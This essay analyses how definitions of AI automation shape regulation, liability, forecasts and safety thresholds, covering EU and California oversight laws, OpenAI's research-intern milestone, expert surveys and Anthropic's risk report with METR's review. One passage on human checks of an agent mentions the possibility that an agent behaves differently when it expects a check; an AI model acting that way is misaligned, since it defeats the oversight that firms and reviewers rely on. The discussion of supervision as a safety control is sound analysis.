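Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains that, under the guidelines, a tool that ranks job candidates stays high-risk even if a manager signs off the final hire. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this is because human involvement can't change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it. This resembles the view that the machine does the ranking and the manager does a separate job, although the Commission is classifying risk, not labour.

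Employers don't have to follow these oversight rules yet. After amendments in 2026, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Any estimate of how much work the rules will create for overseers is therefore still a guess.

California's rule on dismissals is more specific about the mental work a human reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses.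 If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

Suppose a system recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for arriving late 12 times. A reviewer who signed without looking would not have corroborated anything. The law lets her use the same data as the system, so she could count the 12 late arrivals in the time-clock records and finish in five minutes. If she also read his personnel file, she might learn that his manager had agreed to a later start. Both reviews could plausibly count as corroboration, though only the longer one would have saved his job. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the law describes a duty to conduct an "independent investigation", which would have made the five-minute review much harder to defend. The final text omits that phrase and doesn't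 require the reviewer to have any particular training.

Much may depend on the word "primarily". National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* says the law doesn't define the word and predicts lawsuits over its meaning. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. That gives employers a reason to record what the reviewer examined. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

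Some arguments for the law would apply even to a system that never made mistakes. In a California Senate press release, Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, said that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans", and a supporter appealed to the dignity of work. But the ban on using misleading output is meant to catch errors. Lawmakers may therefore have doubted the system's capability as well, so a legal requirement for a human doesn't show that the system could have done the job alone.

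Other Californian laws protect particular professions. Hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that lawyers are barred from "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs, to AI. If a lawyer chooses the argument, an agent writes the brief, and the lawyer rewrites one page, a court may have to decide whether she has fully handed over the work. That is much the same question as whether the analyst's project is fully automated.

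### What a signature is worth

A professional who signs for a piece of work often agrees to bear the consequences if it is wrong. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) describes a focus group of software architects, who decide how the parts of a large program fit together. The group held that a human must always be accountable, but one participant predicted that "a single person on a huge system will not be accepted". The alternatives were for the company supplying the AI to pay for any damage, or for the user to employ enough staff to really oversee the system. Only employing more staff necessarily adds human labour.

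Suppose a freelance architect signs for a payment system that an agent designed, and promises to cover the client's losses if the design has a serious fault. A fault would cost $500,000. She spends 10 hours checking the design, at $150 an hour, and reduces the chance of a fault from 3% to 1%. Her check costs $1,500 and prevents an average loss of $10,000. The remaining 1% leaves her with an expected loss of $5,000, so she has to charge $6,500 to break even. If a fault would cost twice as much, she would have to charge another $5,000 for the same 10 hours.

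The $5,000 looks like the price of a separate service, even when the same architect also checks the design, because an insurer could bear the risk without checking it. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell "liability-as-a-service", meaning work by agents that comes with a guarantee. The price would include a premium, which would be higher for tasks that are harder to verify. They cite ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, which obtained a certificate based on adversarial simulations so that insurers could cover its agents. They think some platforms will both verify and insure the work, while others will leave the risk to insurers.

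Bearing risk arguably counts as labour because it affects how well she checks. Her client can't see how carefully she read the design, but values her judgement partly because he knows she would pay for a fault. The same 10 hours from someone with nothing to lose might be worth less. Insurance can weaken this incentive, which is one reason insurers often leave part of a loss with the policyholder. Even with insurance, though, a fault could damage her professional reputation.

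Bearing risk can therefore improve her work without being a kind of work itself. Similarly, a commission may make a salesperson try harder, but nobody counts it as extra hours. The architect's 10 hours are cognitive labour, and so is the thought she gives to whether she should sign. Her promise to pay is a separate service. If her checks stopped making any difference and the client still wanted her signature, the agent would have automated the design and she would be providing only insurance.

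People can also take the blame for results they had little power to change. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the researcher Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for such people, such as the human driver in an Uber autonomous-vehicle crash, and explains that blaming the operator hides the failure of the larger system. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on using agents in smaller companies, warns against turning employees into "liability buffers" who are "formally responsible but practically powerless". These employees bear a lot of risk, but their presence shows very little about how much human work the task needs.

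*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that in public bodies, the people responsible for a decision must have discretion over it as well as a reason to fear punishment, and that democratic legitimacy depends on this even when AI helps with the work. That is a good reason to keep an official who can refuse a recommendation, but the argument doesn't require her to do the analysis or take long to decide.

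Different people can also hold different kinds of responsibility. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) separates the authority to approve an action from legal liability, professional accountability and moral responsibility. A director might approve the payment system, the architect might answer to her profession, and a court might make the company pay. A human could therefore remain accountable both for a project that needs three people's careful attention and for one that nobody examines.

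### Checking a system that may not need it

A firm may also keep a person because it doesn't know how reliable its agent is. Suppose a serious error in a customer report would cost the mail-order firm $20,000, and the analyst's 2-hour check costs $100 and catches every serious error. The agent has written 300 reports without a serious error. If future reports are like these, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% will contain one. At 1%, errors would cost an average of $200 per report, twice the cost of the check, so a cautious firm would keep paying for it.

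After 3,000 reports without a serious error, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.1%, or $20 per report, so the check costs more than the risk it removes. The agent may have been equally reliable all along, but the firm now knows more about it, partly from the checks that found nothing.

The check stops being worth $100 after about 600 clean reports. At 50 projects a year, the firm would take 12 years to collect that evidence, so it would probably need to rely on other firms' records. If one error could cost $20 million, the firm would need about 600,000 clean reports before dropping the check. With stakes that high, a firm might keep the check indefinitely or restrict what the agent can do. The old record would also become less useful if there were a new version of the agent, or any sign that the agent behaved differently when it expected a check.

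It can be impossible to tell from outside whether such a check makes up for missing capability. If the agent would make a serious error in one report in 100, the analyst is protecting the firm from a real weakness. If the agent would make none, the firm is paying her only because it can't be sure of that. The firm would keep her in both cases, but removing her would cause losses only in the first.

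Catalini and colleagues argue that a company should not expand automated work that can't cover the cost of its own liability, and should improve verification first. A company that follows this advice may deliberately stop short of full automation even with a capable system. The analyst's checking is then labour needed to use the agent safely. The comparison with a car inspector, who works but doesn't drive the car, favours the view that the analyst has a separate task, provided she only checks the report.

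### Whose goals the work serves

Even if the agents could run the mail-order firm legally, safely and with insurance, its owner would still decide what she wanted from it. *The Integrator Advantage* includes goal-setting, along with approval and liability, in a "Human Responsibility Core" that should stay with people. Choosing what one wants should not count as labour, because if it did, no economy could ever be fully automated. Diners would otherwise count as working when they chose from a menu, even if machines grew, cooked and served all the food.

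Having a preference is different from finding out which goal would serve it. Suppose the owner wants a steady income and wants her staff to keep their jobs. She can want these things without anyone doing skilled work. But to choose well between trying to keep more customers, raising prices and opening a shop, someone has to study the market, estimate the results and compare the risks. She could pay a consultant to do this, so it is cognitive labour even when she does it herself, and an agent could take it over.

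Deciding what you want and working out how to get it are harder to separate when you discover your preferences by looking at the options. An AI agent might show a firm's owner a plan that raises profits by closing the warehouse, and she might realise that she cares more about the people there than she had thought. She may need several evenings to decide, but, as with choosing a holiday, effort alone doesn't make the decision a service that someone else could perform for her. A consultant could help her get more of what she wants by finding a better way to protect the warehouse jobs, but if the consultant decided that she shouldn't care about those jobs, the firm would be serving the consultant's wishes.

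Professional directors differ from the owner because shareholders pay them to choose goals on their behalf. Most of that is skilled work, which directors can do badly. An agent that chose a company's strategy would therefore have automated a large part of management, even if shareholders could still reject the strategy because they disliked its effect on staff. But if shareholders had to study the accounts to check whether the agent was serving their interests, they would be doing an auditor's work.

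## How the definition changes milestones and forecasts

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, and it plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither name specifies how much of the work people may still do. If the analyst's agent studied AI models instead of customers, it might count as a research intern today under a definition that allows 4 hours of supervision, but not under one that allows none. Forecasts of when AI will do all human work depend on similar choices and can differ by decades.

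### The research intern

OpenAI (2025) set out both goals in an October livestream. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, spoke of "quite capable AI research interns" that would use a lot of computing power and "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman called the same thing "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant", and warned that the company had missed goals badly before. Pachocki said models could already do tasks that take people about five hours, but neither man said how long the intern's tasks would be or set a limit on how much help it could have. They promised an effect on human researchers, and The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported the goal that way.

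By spring the goal had become more specific. Pachocki told Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, that researchers would be able to delegate to the intern tasks "that would take a person a few days". Heaven describes the intern as taking on a small number of specific research problems "by itself". In April, on the Unsupervised Learning podcast episode *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), Pachocki said an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it works "mostly autonomously" and how specific its instructions have to be. A researcher might ask the intern to try a particular idea for improving a model. He didn't expect any system that year to be able to work from an instruction like "go solve alignment" (making AI systems pursue what people intend).

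When OpenAI announced in September that it had met the goal, it defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's new definition is more exact than the October 2025 one. It isn't obviously easier to meet, because it adds a task length of a few days and interns normally work under someone's direction. But it no longer includes the effect on researchers. OpenAI addresses that separately in the announcement, saying its data fit many staff members' impression that agents are speeding up research.

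The September wording on autonomy is weaker than the spring wording. The September definition matches what Pachocki said in April if "direction" means only choosing the task and explaining what is wanted. But if it also covers stepping in to correct the agent, a few days of work under direction is a lower standard than a few days of mostly autonomous work. OpenAI's usage data suggest it does, since people intervened in over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. So the standard probably dropped a little after the spring, although the original was too vague for anyone to prove that OpenAI missed it.

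The definition also doesn't specify a required success rate. An agent that finishes one in ten three-day tasks "can" carry out such tasks under the definition, but a manager who said that a human intern "can" do them would mean that the intern usually succeeds. According to OpenAI's later figures, agents succeeded at an estimated 35% of its 4-to-8-hour research tasks in October.

OpenAI judged the result itself, "according to our measurements". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) also attributes the finding to the company's own metrics, and Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The claim may still be true, and OpenAI published evidence it could have kept private, including the unflattering figure on interventions. But nobody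 outside the company can repeat the measurements, and OpenAI released the definition together with the announcement that it had met it.

A comparison with real interns would be easier to check. The Information reported in July that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. OpenAI could test this by giving interns and agents the same tasks and the same amount of a researcher's time, then having someone grade the results without knowing who produced them. The comparison would still leave out a common reason for hiring interns, which is to train people who may later do the supervising.

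### The researcher planned for 2028

In the livestream, Pachocki described the second milestone as a system capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects" and as a "fully automated AI researcher". Altman offered it as a replacement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he called "hugely overloaded". He thought it was more useful to aim for a true automated researcher "and define what that means".

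OpenAI later described ambitious plans for the system but was less clear about what people would do. Heaven reports that the company plans a system of many agents that can handle problems too large or complex for humans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki thinks data centres could eventually do the work of whole companies such as OpenAI or Google, with only a handful of people. He also told Heaven that "you still want people in charge and setting the goals". At the time, AI could do in a weekend experiments that had once taken him a week to code, but he wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

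In September, OpenAI wrote that it aims to build an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". This description doesn't include the words "fully" or "autonomously". Kahn describes the goal as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision, but OpenAI doesn't promise in its announcement that the system will choose its own questions.

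The new wording covers two very different systems. Suppose a research project would take a person six months, or about 1,000 hours. With one system, a researcher spends 100 hours finding errors and suggesting better methods. With another, she reads a summary for an hour a week, 26 hours in all, and never changes anything. She is there because the company doesn't want an agent using its computers unwatched. Both systems work under human supervision, but only the second has autonomously delivered a larger project, which is what Pachocki promised in 2025.

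OpenAI may have changed the wording for safety reasons. In a separate post that Kahn quotes, Pachocki writes that the challenge is to automate research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". If safety was the reason, the change concerns what OpenAI will permit the system to do, and the company may still expect it to be capable of working alone. To show in March 2028 that it has reached the original goal, OpenAI would need to report what the supervisors contributed, and not only that they were present.

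### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI since 2016, asks about two milestones that sound almost the same. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". In the short definition AI Impacts gives for its 2023 survey, full automation of labour arrives when it would be possible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

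Researchers gave a far later year for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation than for a 50% chance that they could do every task. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is largely a set of tasks, and a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
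| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The occupation figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey. It also reports the years by which researchers gave a 10% chance, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, which are much closer together. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large, and that differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions may explain part of it.

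The exception for jury service may explain why the milestone for tasks received an earlier date than the one for occupations. The short definition for occupations has no such exception, so someone who thinks people will always prefer a human priest or footballer could put that milestone very late, or never expect it. The word "unaided" can't directly explain the gap, because it appears in the definition for tasks, and so the milestone that explicitly rules out human help received the earlier date.

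People may also imagine different work when they read the two questions. "Every task" may suggest a list of separate jobs, such as translating a page or adding up a column. "Every occupation" may remind them that an accountant also has to notice what nobody asked about, deal with colleagues and decide what to do next. These are tasks too, but they are easy to leave off a list, just as someone counting the agent's steps in the 40-hour project can leave out the hour in which the analyst put it back on course. Thinking about whole professions may also make it harder to ignore adoption.

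The two questions may also have had different conditions. The paper's abstract says the date for tasks assumes that science continues undisrupted, but doesn't repeat this for occupations. Allowing for wars or other disruption might add some years to the date for occupations, but would hardly explain the 69-year gap between the two dates.

Whatever the cause, the gap is a good reason not to treat either date as precise. Changes between surveys are more informative because AI Impacts asked about the same milestones each time. Both dates moved earlier in both of the later surveys. But even the newest answers are nearly two years old and came before many of the agents discussed here. About 10% of the 19,874 invitations received a response, 1,580 people remained in the analysis, and the authors think this sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

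### What each definition of AGI allows

Some forecasters give a date without defining what they expect. The State of AI Report, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". The blogger Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade this after a year, since the report doesn't define AGI.

He contrasts it with LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In his summary, LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. He gives the panel's median date as 2050. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* dates the survey to April and May 2026.

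OpenAI's charter instead describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition requires less breadth than LEAP's and sets no limit on cost. But it explicitly requires autonomy, which Lee's summary of LEAP's definition doesn't mention.

Suppose an agent writes better customer reports than nine in ten analysts, but only if someone spends an hour redirecting it. At the prices used earlier, that hour costs $50 and the computing $100, far below LEAP's limit of $10,000 for a project that a person does for $2,000. If LEAP's panellists count the combined work of agent and supervisor, the agent passes on this kind of work. It may well fail under OpenAI's wording, because it goes off course without supervision. Another agent might write slightly better-than-average reports with no help, at $20,000 each. It would fit OpenAI's wording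 but fail LEAP's limits on both quality and cost.

LEAP's definition is more demanding overall but possibly more lenient about supervision. It is unclear from Lee's summary whether the definition allows human supervision, so the 2050 date may not be a forecast of when supervisors become unnecessary.

Under a looser definition, AGI can count as already achieved. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including activities it wasn't originally trained for. On that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. 26.2% said AI could already improve itself by helping to build better versions of itself with reduced human involvement.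 "Reduced" is a very easy condition to meet, since the analyst's drop from 40 hours to 4 already meets it. The sample is small and the respondents differ from LEAP's, so the definition can't explain all of the difference between the surveys. Still, it seems unlikely that so many people would have said AGI already existed under LEAP's definition.

### Thresholds for safety

AI companies also use definitions of automation to decide when a model is dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The argument relied partly on a staff survey about what Opus 4.6 could do.

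The argument's central reasoning is sensible. If a model can't do research without people, those people can notice when the research becomes dangerous, and a company can't just run thousands of copies of the model as extra scientists. A threshold at full automation would mark the point where both limits disappear.

In its external review, METR objected that the argument overlooks how AI research could speed up greatly before full automation, which could contribute to the same dangers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR also wrote a second review to cover the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the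 public version of its report.

METR's objection seems right, though its reasons for accepting the conclusion only partly answer that objection. Those reasons suggest that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research itself, but they don't show how much it sped up the people who could.

Suppose a company is 24 months from building a model that needs much stronger safeguards, and the safeguards will take 18 months to prepare. If AI doubles the pace of the company's research, the model arrives after 12 months, six months before the safeguards. People may have supervised every project, so the company would have had no warning from a threshold set at full automation. This scenario is plausible, since METR's autumn assessment estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, while Anthropic's own index showed no work at the fully autonomous level.

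One problem with an acceleration threshold is that the estimate can be imprecise. METR's plausible range for Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times. In the example, the model would arrive after about 18½ months at the low end and 8 months at the high end, so the company couldn't tell whether its safeguards would be ready. Another problem is that AI might also speed up the work on safeguards. A company therefore has reason to watch for both acceleration and full automation, and to act on acceleration even if the estimate is rough.

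### Writing a question that someone can answer

A forecast question is resolvable if people who disagree about AI can still agree, when the date arrives, on whether the event happened. Most of the milestones above leave out something needed for that agreement.

| Milestone | Unit of work | Human help allowed | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined research tasks, some of a few days | "Direction" | Not stated | Not stated |
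| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | None | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Not stated | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers |
| LEAP's AGI, in Lee's summary | 90% of non-physical work | Not stated | Better than the top 10% of experts | Up to five times a person's |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Highly autonomous" | Better than humans | Not stated |

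The amount of human help allowed can change a forecast by years, even when everyone agrees about the technology. Suppose a forecaster has 100 projects like the analyst's and asks when an agent will do at least 80 of them acceptably. Today the agent manages 45 from the directors' request alone, 70 with an hour of help on each project and 90 with 4 hours. At each level of help, its failures halve every year. If the question allows 4 hours of help, the agent has already passed. If it allows 1 hour, the agent will pass in about seven months, and if it allows none, in about a year and a half. If the threshold is 99 projects with no help, the agent will take nearly six years to pass.

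Whoever writes the question also has to specify what kind of help is allowed. A reasonable rule might permit passwords, facts about the firm and a clear statement of what the directors want, but forbid suggestions about method and any hint that a result is wrong.

The estimated cost depends on what the forecaster includes. If each attempt uses $100 of computing and has an independent 45% chance of success, a good report costs about $220 on average. But if an analyst has to spend 2 hours checking whether each attempt is good, the cost rises to about $440, and the agent is no longer working without human help. Forecasters should therefore include failed attempts and checks in the cost unless the question explicitly excludes them.

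A forecasting question about automation needs a quality standard and a way to judge whether the work meets it. The standard could be "acceptable to the client" or "better than the top 10% of experts", as long as the question specifies who will judge the work and whether they will know that a machine did it. If the question covers a large set of tasks, it also needs a required success rate and a rule for tasks where nobody can tell whether the agent succeeded.

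The last choice is whether to measure capability or actual use. A law requiring an analyst's signature could delay full automation for years after AI systems become capable of doing the analyst's work. AI Impacts asks about capability, so its respondents should ignore such a law. Use is easier to observe because firms keep records of who worked on what, but it partly depends on caution, prices and regulation. To answer a question about capability, someone has to fund a test in which humans don't intervene.

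Even a carefully worded forecasting question needs someone trustworthy to judge the outcome. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and for the previous year it recorded two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Lee praises its rule that a prediction with several conditions should be graded on all of them, not just the easiest. That rule can't help with "AGI 2027", which has no conditions to check. A panel could decide whether something has happened, but then forecasters are partly predicting the panel's opinion. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for correcting its report after a critic found an error involving this kind of question.

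OpenAI could still make its 2028 milestone resolvable. It could let outside researchers choose ten projects that would each take a skilled person three months, and publish a budget in advance. Staff could set the goals, approve the use of computers and stop anything dangerous, but if they gave any advice on method, that project would count as a failure. Reviewers would grade the results alongside human papers without knowing which were which. The projects needn't reveal company secrets, because the researchers could use unpublished questions from their own work, as Kirgis and colleagues did.
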